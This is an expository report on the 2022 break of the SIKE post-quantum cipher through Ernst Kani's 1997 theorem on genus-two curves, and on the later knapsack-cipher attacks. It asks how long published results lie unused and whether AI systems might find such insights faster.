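# Old mathematics behind sudden breaks, and whether AI can find the next ones faster

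## What it means for a published result to lie unused

In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two mathematicians at KU Leuven, broke SIKE, a cipher that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was evaluating as a defence against future quantum computers. Their program recovered a secret key at the lowest security setting in about an hour on one computer. It relied mainly on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Sutherland noted in *Breaking post-quantum cryptography with arithmetic geometry* (2023) that Kani's paper has nothing to do with cryptography.

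Until that summer, SIKE's weakness was a *latent insight*. A latent insight is a consequence of published results that nobody has yet drawn. The cipher, conjecture or problem that a latent insight breaks or settles is its *target*, and each published result it depends on is an *ingredient*. All the latent insights in the literature together form an *insight overhang*. Nobody knows how large the overhang is. Its size now matters in practice because AI systems can read far more of the literature than any mathematician could. If the overhang is large, they may be able to find these insights quickly.

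In this report, a result "follows from" earlier work if a competent specialist who had that work at hand and knew the target could derive the result in a modest time with known methods. The strict logical sense is too broad to be useful here, because every theorem follows from the axioms. The attack on SIKE easily meets the narrower definition. In Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), Castryck said that Kani's theorem "was almost immediately applicable" to SIDH, the key-exchange protocol at the core of SIKE. Once he and Decru had seen this, the attack took them a day or two.

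### What protects a cipher

In older ciphers, both parties use the same secret key, so they have to share it before they can write to each other. Public-key ciphers remove that need. Each party picks a private key, computes a public key from it, and publishes the public one. The scheme is secure as long as the computation is easy to do but very hard to reverse.

Sutherland describes a widely used scheme that lets two people, Alice and Bob, create a shared key. They agree openly on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together by a fixed rule, and on a point P on it. Alice picks a secret whole number a and sends Bob the point aP, which is P added to itself a times. Bob picks a secret whole number b and sends Alice bP. Alice multiplies bP by a, Bob multiplies aP by b, and both get abP, from which they derive the key. An eavesdropper sees P, aP and bP. Mathematicians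 believe, but have not proved, that finding abP from these points is as hard as finding a from P and aP, and that finding a is hard.

"Hard" here refers to how the number of steps in an attack grows with the length of the key. If an attack on a key of k binary digits takes about k³ steps, its running time is *polynomial*, and doubling the key length makes the attack only eight times as long. If it takes about 2^(k/2) steps, its running time is *exponential*, and doubling the key length squares the number of steps. Designers want the best attack to be exponential, because then a slightly longer key adds very little work for honest users but makes the attack infeasible. The best known attack on well-chosen elliptic curves is exponential, taking 2^128 steps for a 256-bit key.

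Some attacks fall in between. RSA, another common cipher, relies on the difficulty of recovering two primes from their product N. The fastest known method, the number field sieve, takes roughly exp(1.93 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps. For a 3,072-bit N that is about 2^139 steps, so RSA needs a key twelve times as long for similar protection.

Cryptographers say a cipher has *n-bit security* if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. At 128 bits, a machine doing a billion billion steps per second would need around ten trillion years. NIST's lowest security level requires an attack to take at least as much computation as trying the keys of a block cipher (the older, shared-key kind) with a 128-bit key, according to *The Case for SIKE*, a 2021 defence of the SIKE cipher by Costello, a member of its design team. Costello put the best classical attack on the smallest version of SIKE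 at between 2^117 and 2^135 steps, depending on the attacker's memory, though the lower figure assumes more storage than exists on the planet.

A *break* is an attack that needs far less computation than the designers thought possible. Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, wrote that the best general attacks before 2022 took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of p, the large prime on which the scheme runs, which is exponential in the length of p. Their attack takes polynomial time, though the argument for this is heuristic rather than a full proof. In the final version of the paper, their program breaks the smallest SIKE parameter set in about ten minutes on a single processor core. A core performs a few billion elementary operations per second, so ten minutes is roughly 2^41 operations. Costello counted each isogeny computation (an isogeny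 is a structure-preserving map from one elliptic curve onto another) as a single step, so comparing this figure with his, if anything, understates the gap.

The designers didn't prove that no such attack existed because nobody knows how to. A proof that a public-key cipher resists every fast attack would also settle an open question by proving that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly cannot be solved quickly. The hardness theorems that do exist are conditional. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI proved one about lattices, which are regular grids of points made of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The theorem concerns the problem of finding the grid point closest to a given point. It shows that in n dimensions, even finding a grid point at most n^(1/400) times as far away as the closest one is "NP-hard", so a fast algorithm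 for this would give fast algorithms for every problem with quickly checkable solutions. Nobody had improved on the previous result for more than twenty years, as the hosts of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever discussed. But the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm. And in 1,000 dimensions n^(1/400) is about 1.02, whereas lattice ciphers depend on the difficulty of much looser approximations.

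So people trust a cipher because clever people have tried to break it for a long time and failed. Costello accepted that there is "no substitute for the test of time", but argued for counting the years since anyone last improved the best attack rather than the years since somebody proposed the problem. SIKE looked excellent by that standard. Its estimated security had gone up over ten years, and the design team had shortened its keys as a result, but researchers broke it the following year.

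Costello's argument was reasonable, even though it failed. A decade of failed attacks is good evidence that a scheme resists the methods people tried, which for SIKE meant mostly generic search, but much weaker evidence that it resists an attack based on a theorem nobody had thought to try. If the literature holds many unrecognized insights about ciphers now in use, surviving years of attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems, especially against an attacker who searches where cryptographers don't.

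### From unused hardware to unused ideas

The word "overhang" comes from arguments about computer hardware. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, set out the reasoning after a talk with Carl Shulman. If hardware is the bottleneck for human-level AI, the first such system will use about all the computing power its builders can afford, and further progress has to wait for more chips. If the bottleneck is instead a missing idea about how to write the software, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for it. When they find it, there is far more hardware than one system needs, so they can immediately run many copies or much faster ones. Sandberg concluded that if human-level AI arrives late, the transition will probably be abrupt.

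Later writers have used "overhang" loosely. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is developed. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes efficiency, with new algorithms exploiting existing computing power far better than the old ones did. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers and friends of its author gave several incompatible definitions, and recommends avoiding the term or defining it at each use.

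The pattern these versions share also applies to ideas, with published results in place of chips and the ability to find and combine the right ones in place of software. Results accumulate every year, but the ability to combine them stays limited by how much one person can read and remember. Loosening that limit could make a large share of these results usable at once.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had already made part of this argument. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the book, one reason an AI might improve quickly is the "content" that civilisation has already produced, since a capable system could read the whole internet in a short time. Bostrom was concerned with how this reading would improve the AI's own abilities, rather than with which ciphers it would break or which conjectures it would settle. An objection raised in the discussion of the post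 applies to both questions. A human-level system should already have read most of the internet on its way to becoming human-level. Such easy gains can happen only once, and a series of weaker systems should use them up gradually. One participant replied that the ability to use the material might itself arrive abruptly, then conceded that this abrupt arrival would also need explaining.

The objection has force against an overhang that any reader can exploit. Latent insights seem different, because reading the relevant results is often not enough to connect them. Kristin Lauter, a mathematician who helped develop isogeny-based cryptography, had also worked on abelian surfaces, the two-dimensional analogues of elliptic curves that Kani's theorem concerns, but she did not make the connection. "So shame on me for not thinking about it," she told Quanta Magazine. An AI could likewise have read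 everything and connected little of it. Whether its ability to connect results then improves suddenly or gradually is an empirical question.

Unlike idle chips, latent insights can't be counted directly, because each one becomes visible only when somebody draws it and it stops being latent. Any estimate of how many remain has to start from the insights people have already found and how long those had lain unused.

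### Measuring the neglect

Three dates are enough for a simple measure. Let T be the year in which the target became public, I the year in which the last needed ingredient did, and B the year of the break. Then:

- ingredient age = B − I
- exposure time = B − max(I, T)

Exposure time is the number of years during which the target and every needed ingredient were public and nobody had joined them.

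For SIKE, I is 1997, when Kani published *The number of curves of genus two with elliptic differentials*. T is 2011, when David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, and B is 2022. The ingredient age is 2022 − 1997 = 25 years, and the exposure time is 2022 − 2011 = 11 years.

The 11 years between SIDH's publication and its break are a fairer measure of neglect than the 25 years between Kani's theorem and the break, because SIDH did not exist for the first fourteen of those 25 years. Chagas (2022), in *Mathematics works in serendipitous ways*, traces the theorem to work that Kani began with Gerhard Frey in the 1980s, whose aims were purely theoretical. Ingredient age also has no upper limit. An attack that used a theorem of Euclid's would score over two thousand years, but that wouldn't show that cryptographers had overlooked anything for that long.

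In this case, exposure time also depends less than ingredient age on what one counts as an ingredient. The attack glues two elliptic curves into a more complicated object, and the formulas for the first step of that computation come from a 2000 paper by Everett Howe, Franck Leprévost and Bjorn Poonen. If that paper counts as a needed ingredient, I moves to 2000 and the ingredient age drops to 22 years. The exposure time stays at 11 years because both papers are older than the target.

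The exposure time is more sensitive to the choice of target. NIST received the first submissions to its competition, including SIKE, in 2017, and with T = 2017 the exposure time would be only five years. The earlier date is right because the attack breaks the SIDH protocol that SIKE is built on, but other cases will be less clear.

The number of years a scheme has been public also doesn't measure how much scrutiny it has received. Costello guessed that orders of magnitude more people could sketch the main problem behind lattice ciphers than the one behind SIKE, so people probably spent far fewer hours seriously attacking SIKE in its eleven years than they would have spent on a more familiar scheme in the same time.

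### Retrieval, recombination and new theory

Discoveries differ in how much of the answer was in print beforehand, and it helps to separate three grades.

*Retrieval* is finding a complete published answer to a question still thought to be open. The answer only has to be recognised, though it may be in another field's vocabulary or in a remark in a paper about something else. *Recombination* is getting a new answer by joining published results for the first time. The attack on SIKE is an example, since no paper before 2022 contained it but its main parts were all in print. *New theory* is needed when the discoverer must create at least one ingredient of the answer.

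Only retrieval and recombination draw on an insight overhang. When the discoverer has to create an ingredient, the last ingredient appears in the same year as the break, so I equals B and the exposure time is zero, however old the rest of the mathematics is.

The borders are blurred, since almost every recombination takes some new work. Castryck and Decru had to turn Kani's theorem into a procedure that recovers the secret key piece by piece, and then program it. Their attack falls short of new theory under the specialist test described earlier, because two experts who had the theorem needed a couple of days. The number field sieve counts as new theory under the same test. It grew from an idea for factoring numbers that John Pollard circulated in a letter in 1988, as Costello recounts. It uses arithmetic in number fields, which mathematicians had studied for more than a century, but a specialist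 who knew all of that algebra would still have had to invent the method.

An AI system that only retrieves and recombines published results might work through the stock of unused ones very fast, but it would tend to take the easiest finds first, and after that its pace would depend on how quickly new publications added to the stock. A system that produces new theory has no such limit, and it also adds ingredients that others can use. To tell the two kinds of system apart, someone has to go through the problems each has solved, one at a time, and establish which ingredients each solution needed and when they appeared.

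## Kani's 1997 theorem and the 2022 attack on SIKE

The points of an elliptic curve are the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + x, plus one extra point that serves as zero. The rule for adding them makes any three points on a straight line sum to zero. Cryptographers take the coordinates from a finite number system instead of the real numbers, so each curve has finitely many points. In SIDH that system has p² elements, where p is a prime several hundred binary digits long.

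A point is *n-torsion* if n copies of it sum to zero. For the values of n that matter here, a curve has n² such points, and all of them are whole-number combinations of two well-chosen ones.

An isogeny maps one elliptic curve to another and preserves addition, so the image of a sum is the sum of the images. The points it sends to zero form its *kernel*, and the number of points in the kernel is the isogeny's *degree*. The kernel is enough to work out the isogeny and the curve it maps to. Degrees multiply when one isogeny follows another, so a chain of 67 isogenies of degree 3, each easy to compute, makes one isogeny of degree 3^67. Every isogeny also has a *dual*, which maps the second curve back to the first. Applying an isogeny and then its dual multiplies each point by the degree.

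SIDH uses a family of about p/12 curves, called supersingular curves. Each curve has three outgoing isogenies of degree 2 and four of degree 3, which connect the family into a network where a fairly short random walk can end almost anywhere. The best known methods for finding a path between two given curves in this network take exponential time, even on a quantum computer.

### The exchange and its extra points

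Castryck's 2022 VaNTAGe seminar talk, *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman*, traces isogeny-based key exchange to Jean-Marc Couveignes, who proposed a version in 1997, the year of Kani's theorem. His paper was rejected and circulated among a few experts until Rostovtsev and Stolbunov rediscovered the idea in 2006. In 2010 Childs, Jao and Soukharev found a quantum attack on that version that runs in subexponential, though not polynomial, time. Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH in response the following year.

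The prime in SIDH has the form p = 2^e·3^f − 1. The starting curve E is public, as are two points P and Q that generate its 2^e-torsion and two points R and S that generate its 3^f-torsion. Alice picks a secret number a and takes the isogeny α whose kernel consists of the multiples of P + aQ. It has degree 2^e, so it is a walk of e steps of degree 2, ending at a curve A. Bob picks a secret number b and uses R + bS in the same way to get an isogeny β of degree 3^f, ending at a curve B. Alice sends A to Bob, and he sends B to her.

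Alice and Bob must each now repeat their own secret walk from the other's curve, but the plain scheme gives them no way to do it. Alice's secret kernel consists of points on E, and she needs their images on B under β. Bob can't publish β, because anyone could compute its kernel and learn b.

In Jao and De Feo's solution, Bob publishes just two values of his map, β(P) and β(Q). Since β respects addition, Alice can compute β(P) + aβ(Q), which equals β(P + aQ), and this point generates the kernel she needs. Alice publishes α(R) and α(S) for Bob to use in the same way. Both walks then end at the same curve, up to a change of coordinates, and the shared key is a number that doesn't depend on the coordinates.

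So an eavesdropper sees the three curves, the degrees of both secret isogenies, and the images of two torsion points under each, which is more than the two endpoints of a walk. Steven Galbraith of the University of Auckland, quoted in The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*, wrote that the extra points had "always been an annoyance and a potential weakness". Azarderakhsh, Campagna and colleagues (2017) presented SIKE, a version of SIDH, in *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation* two weeks before NIST's submission deadline. SIKE adds a layer to SIDH so that a person can safely keep one public key for a long time, but the layer does not hide the extra points.

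### What Kani wanted to count

Kani was studying curves of *genus two*, whose equations set y² equal to a polynomial of degree five or six in x. A genus-two curve looks like two doughnuts stuck together, whereas an elliptic curve looks like one. Single points on a genus-two curve can't be added together, but pairs of points can, and the pairs form an abelian surface called the curve's *Jacobian*.

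Some genus-two curves *cover* an elliptic curve, meaning that a map wraps the genus-two curve around the elliptic curve a fixed number of times, N. Legendre and Jacobi wrote down the first examples in 1832. The covered elliptic curves come in pairs with the same N, so Kani asked how many genus-two curves, if any, cover a given pair of elliptic curves in this way for a given N.

The tool was a gluing construction from Kani's joint work with Frey. It starts with two elliptic curves and matches the N-torsion points of one with those of the other. The matching must respect addition and invert the *Weil pairing*, a function that assigns an N-th root of unity to any two N-torsion points. The construction then takes the surface of all pairs made of one point from each curve and treats every matched pair as zero. The result is a new abelian surface. Usually it is the Jacobian of a genus-two curve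 that covers both of the original curves, and every such curve arises this way. For some matchings the construction fails, and the new surface is a product of two elliptic curves instead.

The simplest example of this failure is a curve glued to itself. Suppose N = 2 and every 2-torsion point is matched with itself. The map that sends a pair (X, Y) of points on the curve to (X + Y, X − Y) sends exactly the matched pairs to zero, so the glued surface is the image of this map. That image is again the surface of all pairs of points on the curve, so the gluing fails because its result is still a product of two curves.

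To count the genus-two curves, Kani had to count the failures and subtract them. For prime N (other than the characteristic of the number system, which is p in SIDH) the result is

number of curves = N³ − N − ½ [h(N − 1) + h(2(N − 2)) + … + h(N − 1)],

where h(m) is the number of isogenies of degree m from one curve to the other, and the bracket has a term h(k(N − k)) for each k from 1 to N − 1. With N = 2 and a typical curve glued to itself, N³ − N = 6 matchings exist. The bracket has the single term h(1), which is 2, for the map that leaves every point alone and the one that changes its sign. So one matching of the six fails, the one just described.

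For general N Kani needed a new notion, the *isogeny diamond*. A diamond of order N consists of an isogeny between two elliptic curves, C and B, and two subgroups of its kernel that satisfy three conditions:

- the sizes of the subgroups multiply to the degree of the isogeny;
- the sizes add up to N;
- the subgroups have only the zero point in common.

Each subgroup gives an intermediate curve between C and B. The diamond is a square with C and B at opposite corners and these intermediate curves, E and D, at the other two. It has two routes from C to B, and its opposite sides have equal degree. Kani's criterion is that gluing C to B along their N-torsion gives a product of elliptic curves exactly when the matching comes from a diamond of order N. The product is then E × D.

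### From the criterion to a test

Bob's secret isogeny β has degree 3^f, while the points he publishes have orders that are powers of two. Chaining isogenies multiplies their degrees, so a chain that includes β can never have a power of two as its degree. Degrees add in a diamond, so an attacker can pick a second isogeny γ from E, of degree c = 2^e − 3^f. Then β and γ are two sides of a diamond of order 2^e, and Bob has published the values of β on the 2^e-torsion.

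Given a curve B and two points P′ and Q′ on it, the attacker can use Castryck and Decru's test to check whether some isogeny of degree 3^f from E to B takes P to P′ and Q to Q′.

1. Build an isogeny γ of degree c from E to some curve C, and compute γ(P) and γ(Q).
2. Glue C to B by matching γ(P) with P′ and γ(Q) with Q′.
3. Compute the glued surface through a chain of e small steps. Each is a *(2,2)-isogeny*, a map between abelian surfaces whose kernel has four points.
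4. See whether the surface at the end is a product of two elliptic curves.

If the isogeny exists, the matching inverts the Weil pairing as required. An isogeny of degree d raises the pairing of two points to the power d, so the pairings on C and B are the pairing of P and Q raised to the powers c and 3^f. Multiplying them gives that pairing raised to the power 2^e, which is 1. By Kani's criterion, the chain must then end in a product.

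The paper by Howe, Leprévost and Poonen covers the first step of the chain, which joins two elliptic curves into a Jacobian. The later steps are Richelot isogenies, whose formulas date from the nineteenth century. The equation of the genus-two curve is y² = g₁g₂g₃, with three quadratic factors, and the formula for the next curve divides by a number δ computed from their coefficients. When δ is zero, the next surface is a product of elliptic curves, so the program checks whether δ is zero at the last step.

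When no such isogeny exists, the chain can still be computed, but it is not expected to end at a product. Sutherland counts roughly p³/2880 abelian surfaces of the relevant kind, of which about p²/288 are products. If the endpoint behaves like a random choice, a wrong guess reaches a product with probability about 10/p. For the prime in Microsoft's SIKEp217 challenge, that is about one in 2^213. Nobody has proved that the endpoint is random enough, which is one reason the argument for the attack's speed was heuristic.

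The attacker uses this yes-or-no test to recover Bob's key by working backwards from the public curve B. Four isogenies of degree 3 lead out of B, and one of them retraces Bob's last step. The attacker tests whether an isogeny of degree 3^(f−1) reaches each neighbour from E with the right values at P and Q. Only the true neighbour should pass. The attacker moves there and repeats the test with three candidates, since the fourth leads back to B. Each step back gives one base-3 digit of b. Two tests are enough to find a digit, because if two candidates fail, the third must be right. Bob's walk in Microsoft's challenge has 67 steps, so trying every key would take about 9 × 10^31 attempts, whereas this procedure needs about 134 tests, plus some extra at the start.

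That extra work comes from γ, the hardest part to build. An isogeny of a huge degree c is usually infeasible to compute unless c factors into small primes. But the curve y² = x³ + x has an unusual symmetry, which sends (x, y) to (−x, iy), where i is a square root of −1 in the number system. Applying the symmetry twice changes the sign of a point, so it acts like a square root of −1. If i(X) is the result of applying it to a point X, the map that sends X to uX + v·i(X) has degree u² + v². This map can therefore serve as γ when c is a sum of two squares. SIKE's designers used this curve in their first submission and later switched to a close neighbour with a similar symmetry.

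Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, estimated that c has a suitable form with probability about 1/√e, or about one in ten for e = 110. The attacker can improve the odds by guessing several steps at once or by using a smaller power of two. This search depends only on the published parameters, so an attacker can do it once for all users.

### One step with small numbers

The slides for the 2023 version of *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* use the degrees 2^6 = 64 and 3^3 = 27. Suppose Bob took four steps of degree 3 from the curve E, given by y² = x³ + x, to the curve B. The attacker wants to find the curve Bob reached after three steps.

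B has four neighbours. The attacker picks one, E₁, and maps Bob's published points to it. If E₁ is the right neighbour, this reverses Bob's last step, and the step and its reversal together multiply every point by 3. Multiplying by 43 undoes that, because 3 × 43 = 129 = 2 × 64 + 1 and 64 copies of any of these points sum to zero. If the guess was right, the attacker now has the images of P and Q on E₁ under an isogeny of degree 27.

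The second isogeny, γ, must have degree 64 − 27 = 37 so that the degrees of the diamond's two sides add up to 64. Since 37 = 1² + 6², we can let γ send each point X to X + 6·i(X). This γ maps E to itself, so C is E here.

Next the attacker glues E to E₁ and follows six (2,2)-isogenies. The first leads from the pair of elliptic curves to a Jacobian, and the next four lead from one Jacobian to another. If E₁ is the right neighbour, δ is zero at the sixth step and the surface splits. If δ isn't zero, the attacker tries another neighbour. In a toy system with p around 10,000, a wrong neighbour would lead to a split by accident about once in a thousand tries.

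γ becomes a problem at the next digit. After the attacker guesses another step, an isogeny of degree 9 remains, and c = 64 − 9 = 55 is not a sum of two squares. This happens whenever an even number of steps remains, because c then leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and no sum of two squares does. The attacker can guess two steps together, which leaves degree 3 and c = 61 = 5² + 6². It takes less computation to add a known step of degree 3 to the end of the unknown walk, which brings the degree back to 27 and c back to 37, which works.

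### July 2022

NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022. On 22 July Castryck and Decru claimed the $50,000 that Microsoft had offered for solving the SIKEp217 challenge, and on 30 July they posted their paper. The same day, Doge Protocol (2022) quoted the paper's running times on NIST's discussion forum in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Most cryptographers couldn't check them, because the program ran in Magma, an expensive algebra package. *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (Pope, 2022) describes how volunteers rewrote the program in free software within about a day and then made it faster.

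The number in each name below is the length of p in bits. The first two rows are Microsoft's challenges, and the others are the parameter sets submitted to NIST.

| Parameter set | NIST level | First version, July 2022 | SageMath, August 2022 | Revised version, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp182 | none | 4 min | no figure | 55 s |
| SIKEp217 | none | 6 min | 2 min | 85 s |
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 min | 10 min | 10 min |
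| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 h 19 min | 15 min | 20 min |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 h 15 min | 25 min | 55 min |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 h 37 min | 1–2 h | 3 h 15 min |

In the first version, the largest parameter set took about 20 times as long to break as the smallest NIST set. Under the best earlier attack, whose running time grows as the fourth root of p, the ratio would have been about 2^79. Longer keys therefore would not have protected SIKE. Castryck told the VaNTAGe seminar that by October 2022 the volunteers' program broke the smallest NIST set in 22 seconds.

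### How close others had come

Cryptographers had been suspicious for years of the extra information in the scheme, which turned out to be its weakness. StatNano (2022) quotes Dustin Moody, who helped lead NIST's competition, as saying that attackers had tried for a while to exploit it. Christophe Petit made the first serious progress in 2017, and Robert's *Breaking SIDH in Polynomial Time* explains his method. The attacker looks for a map of degree 2^e that combines the secret β with pieces the attacker controls. From Bob's published points, the attacker can work out how this map acts on the 2^e-torsion, which is enough to compute its kernel, then the map itself, and finally β.

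The 2022 attack follows the same plan. But Petit used only maps from an elliptic curve to itself, and such a map has to go along Bob's path and back. This squares the secret degree, so his attack works only if 2^e is larger than 3^(2f). In SIKE, 2^e and 3^f are about equal. De Quehen and six co-authors, including Petit, widened the range of vulnerable parameters in 2021 without reaching SIKE's. Two of those co-authors, Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny, had written *How to not break SIDH* in 2019. *Torsion point attacks on ‘SIDH-like’ cryptosystems* (Kutas and Petit, 2022) surveyed this work shortly before the break.

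On an abelian surface, the map only has to follow the secret path once, so 2^e only needs to be larger than 3^f, which small adjustments can ensure. The missing step was to go up one dimension, which would have been a small step for someone who knew both Petit's method and Kani's criterion.

Martindale and Luciano Maino took the same step in their own attack, posted on 8 August 2022, nine days after Castryck and Decru's. The first version contained an error, which they corrected later that month with a formula that Robert and others had found. The attack in Maino and Martindale (2022) needed no special symmetry of the starting curve, but it did not run in polynomial time. It also required no guessing. The long isogeny between surfaces is a two-by-two table of isogenies between elliptic curves, one of which is the dual of the secret isogeny, so computing the long isogeny once can replace the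 whole series of tests.

The two attacks came within nine days of each other, but they weren't fully independent. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, the later merged paper by Maino, Martindale and colleagues, calls the work "semi-independent". A footnote adds that Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project with similar ideas, and the acknowledgements thank the two for hosting Maino as an intern at KU Leuven. Because both attacks go back in part to the same few people and conversations, they are somewhat better evidence that the idea was ripe than a single discovery would be, but weaker evidence than two independent ones.

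### Any starting curve

David Jao replied on the NIST forum within minutes of the announcement. He called the result legitimate and very impressive, and pointed to a possible repair. Costello had suggested in 2021 that if torsion-point attacks ever worked against SIKE, users could start from a randomly generated curve with no known symmetry. Jao warned in the same message that the attack might not actually depend on the symmetry.

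It did, twelve days later. On 11 August Damien Robert posted a proof that SIDH falls in polynomial time from any starting curve, with no heuristic assumptions. Castryck (2023), in *Breaking SIKE*, gives the simplest case. Write N for 2^e and d for the degree of β, and suppose that N − d happens to be a perfect square, k². Write β* for the dual of β. Define a map Φ on pairs of points, one from E and one from B, by

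Φ(X, Y) = (kX + β*(Y), kY − β(X)).

Anyone can compute the pair (kP, β(P)) from public data, and Φ maps it to zero. The first entry becomes k²P + dP = NP = 0, and the second becomes kβ(P) − kβ(P) = 0. The same is true of (kQ, β(Q)). These two pairs generate the whole kernel of Φ, so the attacker can compute Φ without knowing β. Applying Φ to (X, 0) then gives −β(X) as the second entry, for any point X.

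N − d is almost never a perfect square, but every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, as Lagrange proved in the eighteenth century. The 55 above, for example, is 7² + 2² + 1² + 1². Robert took four copies of each curve and replaced k with a four-by-four table built from the four numbers. The map then acts on an eight-dimensional object, and all the cancellations still work. This technique comes from a 1974 paper by Yuri Zarhin, which also had nothing to do with ciphers. The eight-dimensional computation is slow in practice, but it works for any starting curve, so choosing a different one could not save SIDH.

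The attacks also broke the related schemes B-SIDH and Séta. They don't work against the isogeny schemes CSIDH and SQISign, because users of those schemes publish no images of points under a secret isogeny. The attacks also don't make it easier to find an isogeny between two curves when only the curves are known.

### Why it took eleven years

Kani's 1997 paper counts genus-two curves, and the part that matters for SIKE describes when the construction fails to produce one. A cryptographer who came across the paper would have had to recognize that these exceptions could be used in an attack.

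Cryptographers also found the direction of the argument strange, because surfaces are harder to compute with than curves. Jao told Quanta Magazine that going to more complicated objects to learn about simpler ones was "a very unexpected approach". Kani had already taken this approach in his work with Frey. In the article by Chagas, he called using genus-two curves to learn about elliptic curves "precisely our original strategy".

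Still, unfamiliar mathematics can't be the whole explanation. Lauter knew both subjects. Some cryptographers were already computing chains of isogenies between surfaces by 2019, when Flynn and Ti published *Genus two isogeny cryptography*, but they used these chains to build ciphers and never to attack SIDH.

According to Castryck's talk at the VaNTAGe seminar, Decru also started by trying to build something. The attack grew from his two-year-old idea for a new cryptographic function based on isogenies. The construction failed, but Decru noticed that the approach might work against SIDH. He and Castryck then searched the literature and found Kani's paper, which was easy once they knew what they needed. For most of the eleven years, researchers had not been asking the question that led to the theorem, and it took a failed project to raise it. This is the best-supported explanation for the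 delay, though it rests on the participants' own recollections.

Few people were looking, either. Petit did not open the line of attack that led to the break until 2017, so for the first six of the eleven years nobody was trying to exploit the extra points in this way. After that, a small, overlapping group of researchers did most of the work.

### From attack to tool

The attack computes a secret isogeny from its values at two points, so those values can also serve as a very compact description of an isogeny. Before 2022, the standard way to send an isogeny of enormous degree was to list a chain of small steps, which is possible only if the degree factors into small primes. Robert showed that any isogeny fits inside a higher-dimensional one of convenient degree, just as β fits inside Φ. A sender can now give the degree and the images of two suitable torsion points, and the receiver can compute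 the isogeny's value at any point. Castryck called this the most important by-product of the attack.

Within a year, designers were using the technique behind the attack to build new schemes. Dartois, Leroux, Robert and Wesolowski used it in SQISignHD, a variant of the signature scheme SQISign. Signing takes much less computation in SQISignHD because the signature can describe an isogeny by its values at a few points. Chen and Leroux's SCALLOP-HD did something similar for another family of schemes. FESTA, by Basso, Maino and Pope, uses the attack to decrypt messages. The receiver can unmask the published points and then run the 2022 attack to recover the message. An outsider sees only the masked points, and the attack fails on those.

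Masking was also the main idea for repairing SIDH itself. In M-SIDH, which Fouotsa, Moriya and Petit proposed, Bob multiplies both published images by a secret number λ. The Weil pairing still reveals λ², so the attacker only has to find the right square root. The designers therefore need a torsion order with many different prime factors, since each one doubles the number of square roots to try. That makes the parameters much larger. In 2023, Castryck and Frederik Vercauteren broke some instances of both M-SIDH and FESTA, again using special starting curves. That October, Castryck judged that isogeny-based cryptography remained very active but had been knocked back to the research phase.

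Robert also applied the method to number theory. For fixed p, it can count the points of an elliptic curve over a field with p^n elements in time that grows only as the square of n. It also gives a faster algorithm, with no unproved assumptions, for computing modular polynomials, the equations that determine which elliptic curves are connected by an isogeny of a given degree.

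## Lattice reduction and the knapsack ciphers

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published the best-known knapsack cipher in 1978, and Adi Shamir broke it in 1982. Like the attack on SIKE, the attacks on knapsack ciphers draw on old mathematics, in this case a theory of lattices that goes back to Lagrange and Gauss. But the algorithms that made this theory usable were newer than the cipher, and cryptographers used them within about a year of their appearance.

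### Hiding an easy problem

The ciphers are based on the *subset-sum problem*, also known as the knapsack problem: given a list of whole numbers (the weights) and a total, find which of the weights add up to the total. With n weights there are 2^n subsets to try. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* describes a faster method, which splits the list into two halves, computes every sum each half can make, and looks for a sum from each half that together equal the total. This takes about 2^(n/2) steps and nearly as much memory. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find an algorithm that solves every instance quickly.

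Some lists are easy to split, though. A list is *superincreasing* if each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights before it, as in (2, 7, 11, 21, 42, 89, 180, 354). To split the total 372, we start from the largest weight and work down. The first weight, 354, fits and leaves 18. The next four are too big, 11 fits and leaves 7, and 7 fits and leaves 0. So 372 = 354 + 11 + 7, and no other subset works.

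In Merkle and Hellman's cipher, the receiver keeps such a list private and publishes a disguised version. She picks a modulus larger than the list's sum of 706, say 881, and a multiplier that shares no factor with the modulus, say 588. She multiplies each private weight by 588 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 881. The 2 becomes 1,176 − 881 = 295, the 7 becomes 592, and the public key is (295, 592, 301, 14, 28, 353, 120, 236). In the full cipher she also shuffles the order.

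To send the eight bits 01100001, the standard computer code for the letter "a", the sender adds the second, third and eighth public weights and transmits 592 + 301 + 236 = 1129. The receiver multiplies this by 442, which undoes the multiplier because 588 × 442 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 881. The product, 499,018, leaves remainder 372 when divided by 881. Since the private weights add up to less than 881, 372 must be the exact sum of the private weights in the same three positions. She splits it as above to recover the message.

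The cipher's main attraction was speed. Odlyzko estimates that with 100 weights it could run more than 100 times as fast as RSA with a 500-bit modulus, mostly because it needs one modular multiplication where RSA needs over 500. But its public key was about twenty times as long as RSA's, and encryption doubled the length of messages. Engineers took the idea seriously. The *Bell System Technical Journal* published *Fast Decryption Algorithm for the Knapsack Cryptographic System* in May 1981. AT&T considered using a knapsack cipher but reportedly dropped the idea on the advice of the National Security Agency, according to Gina Kolata's article in *Science*, which a reader copied to Usenet as *Knapsack Code Broken* (1982).

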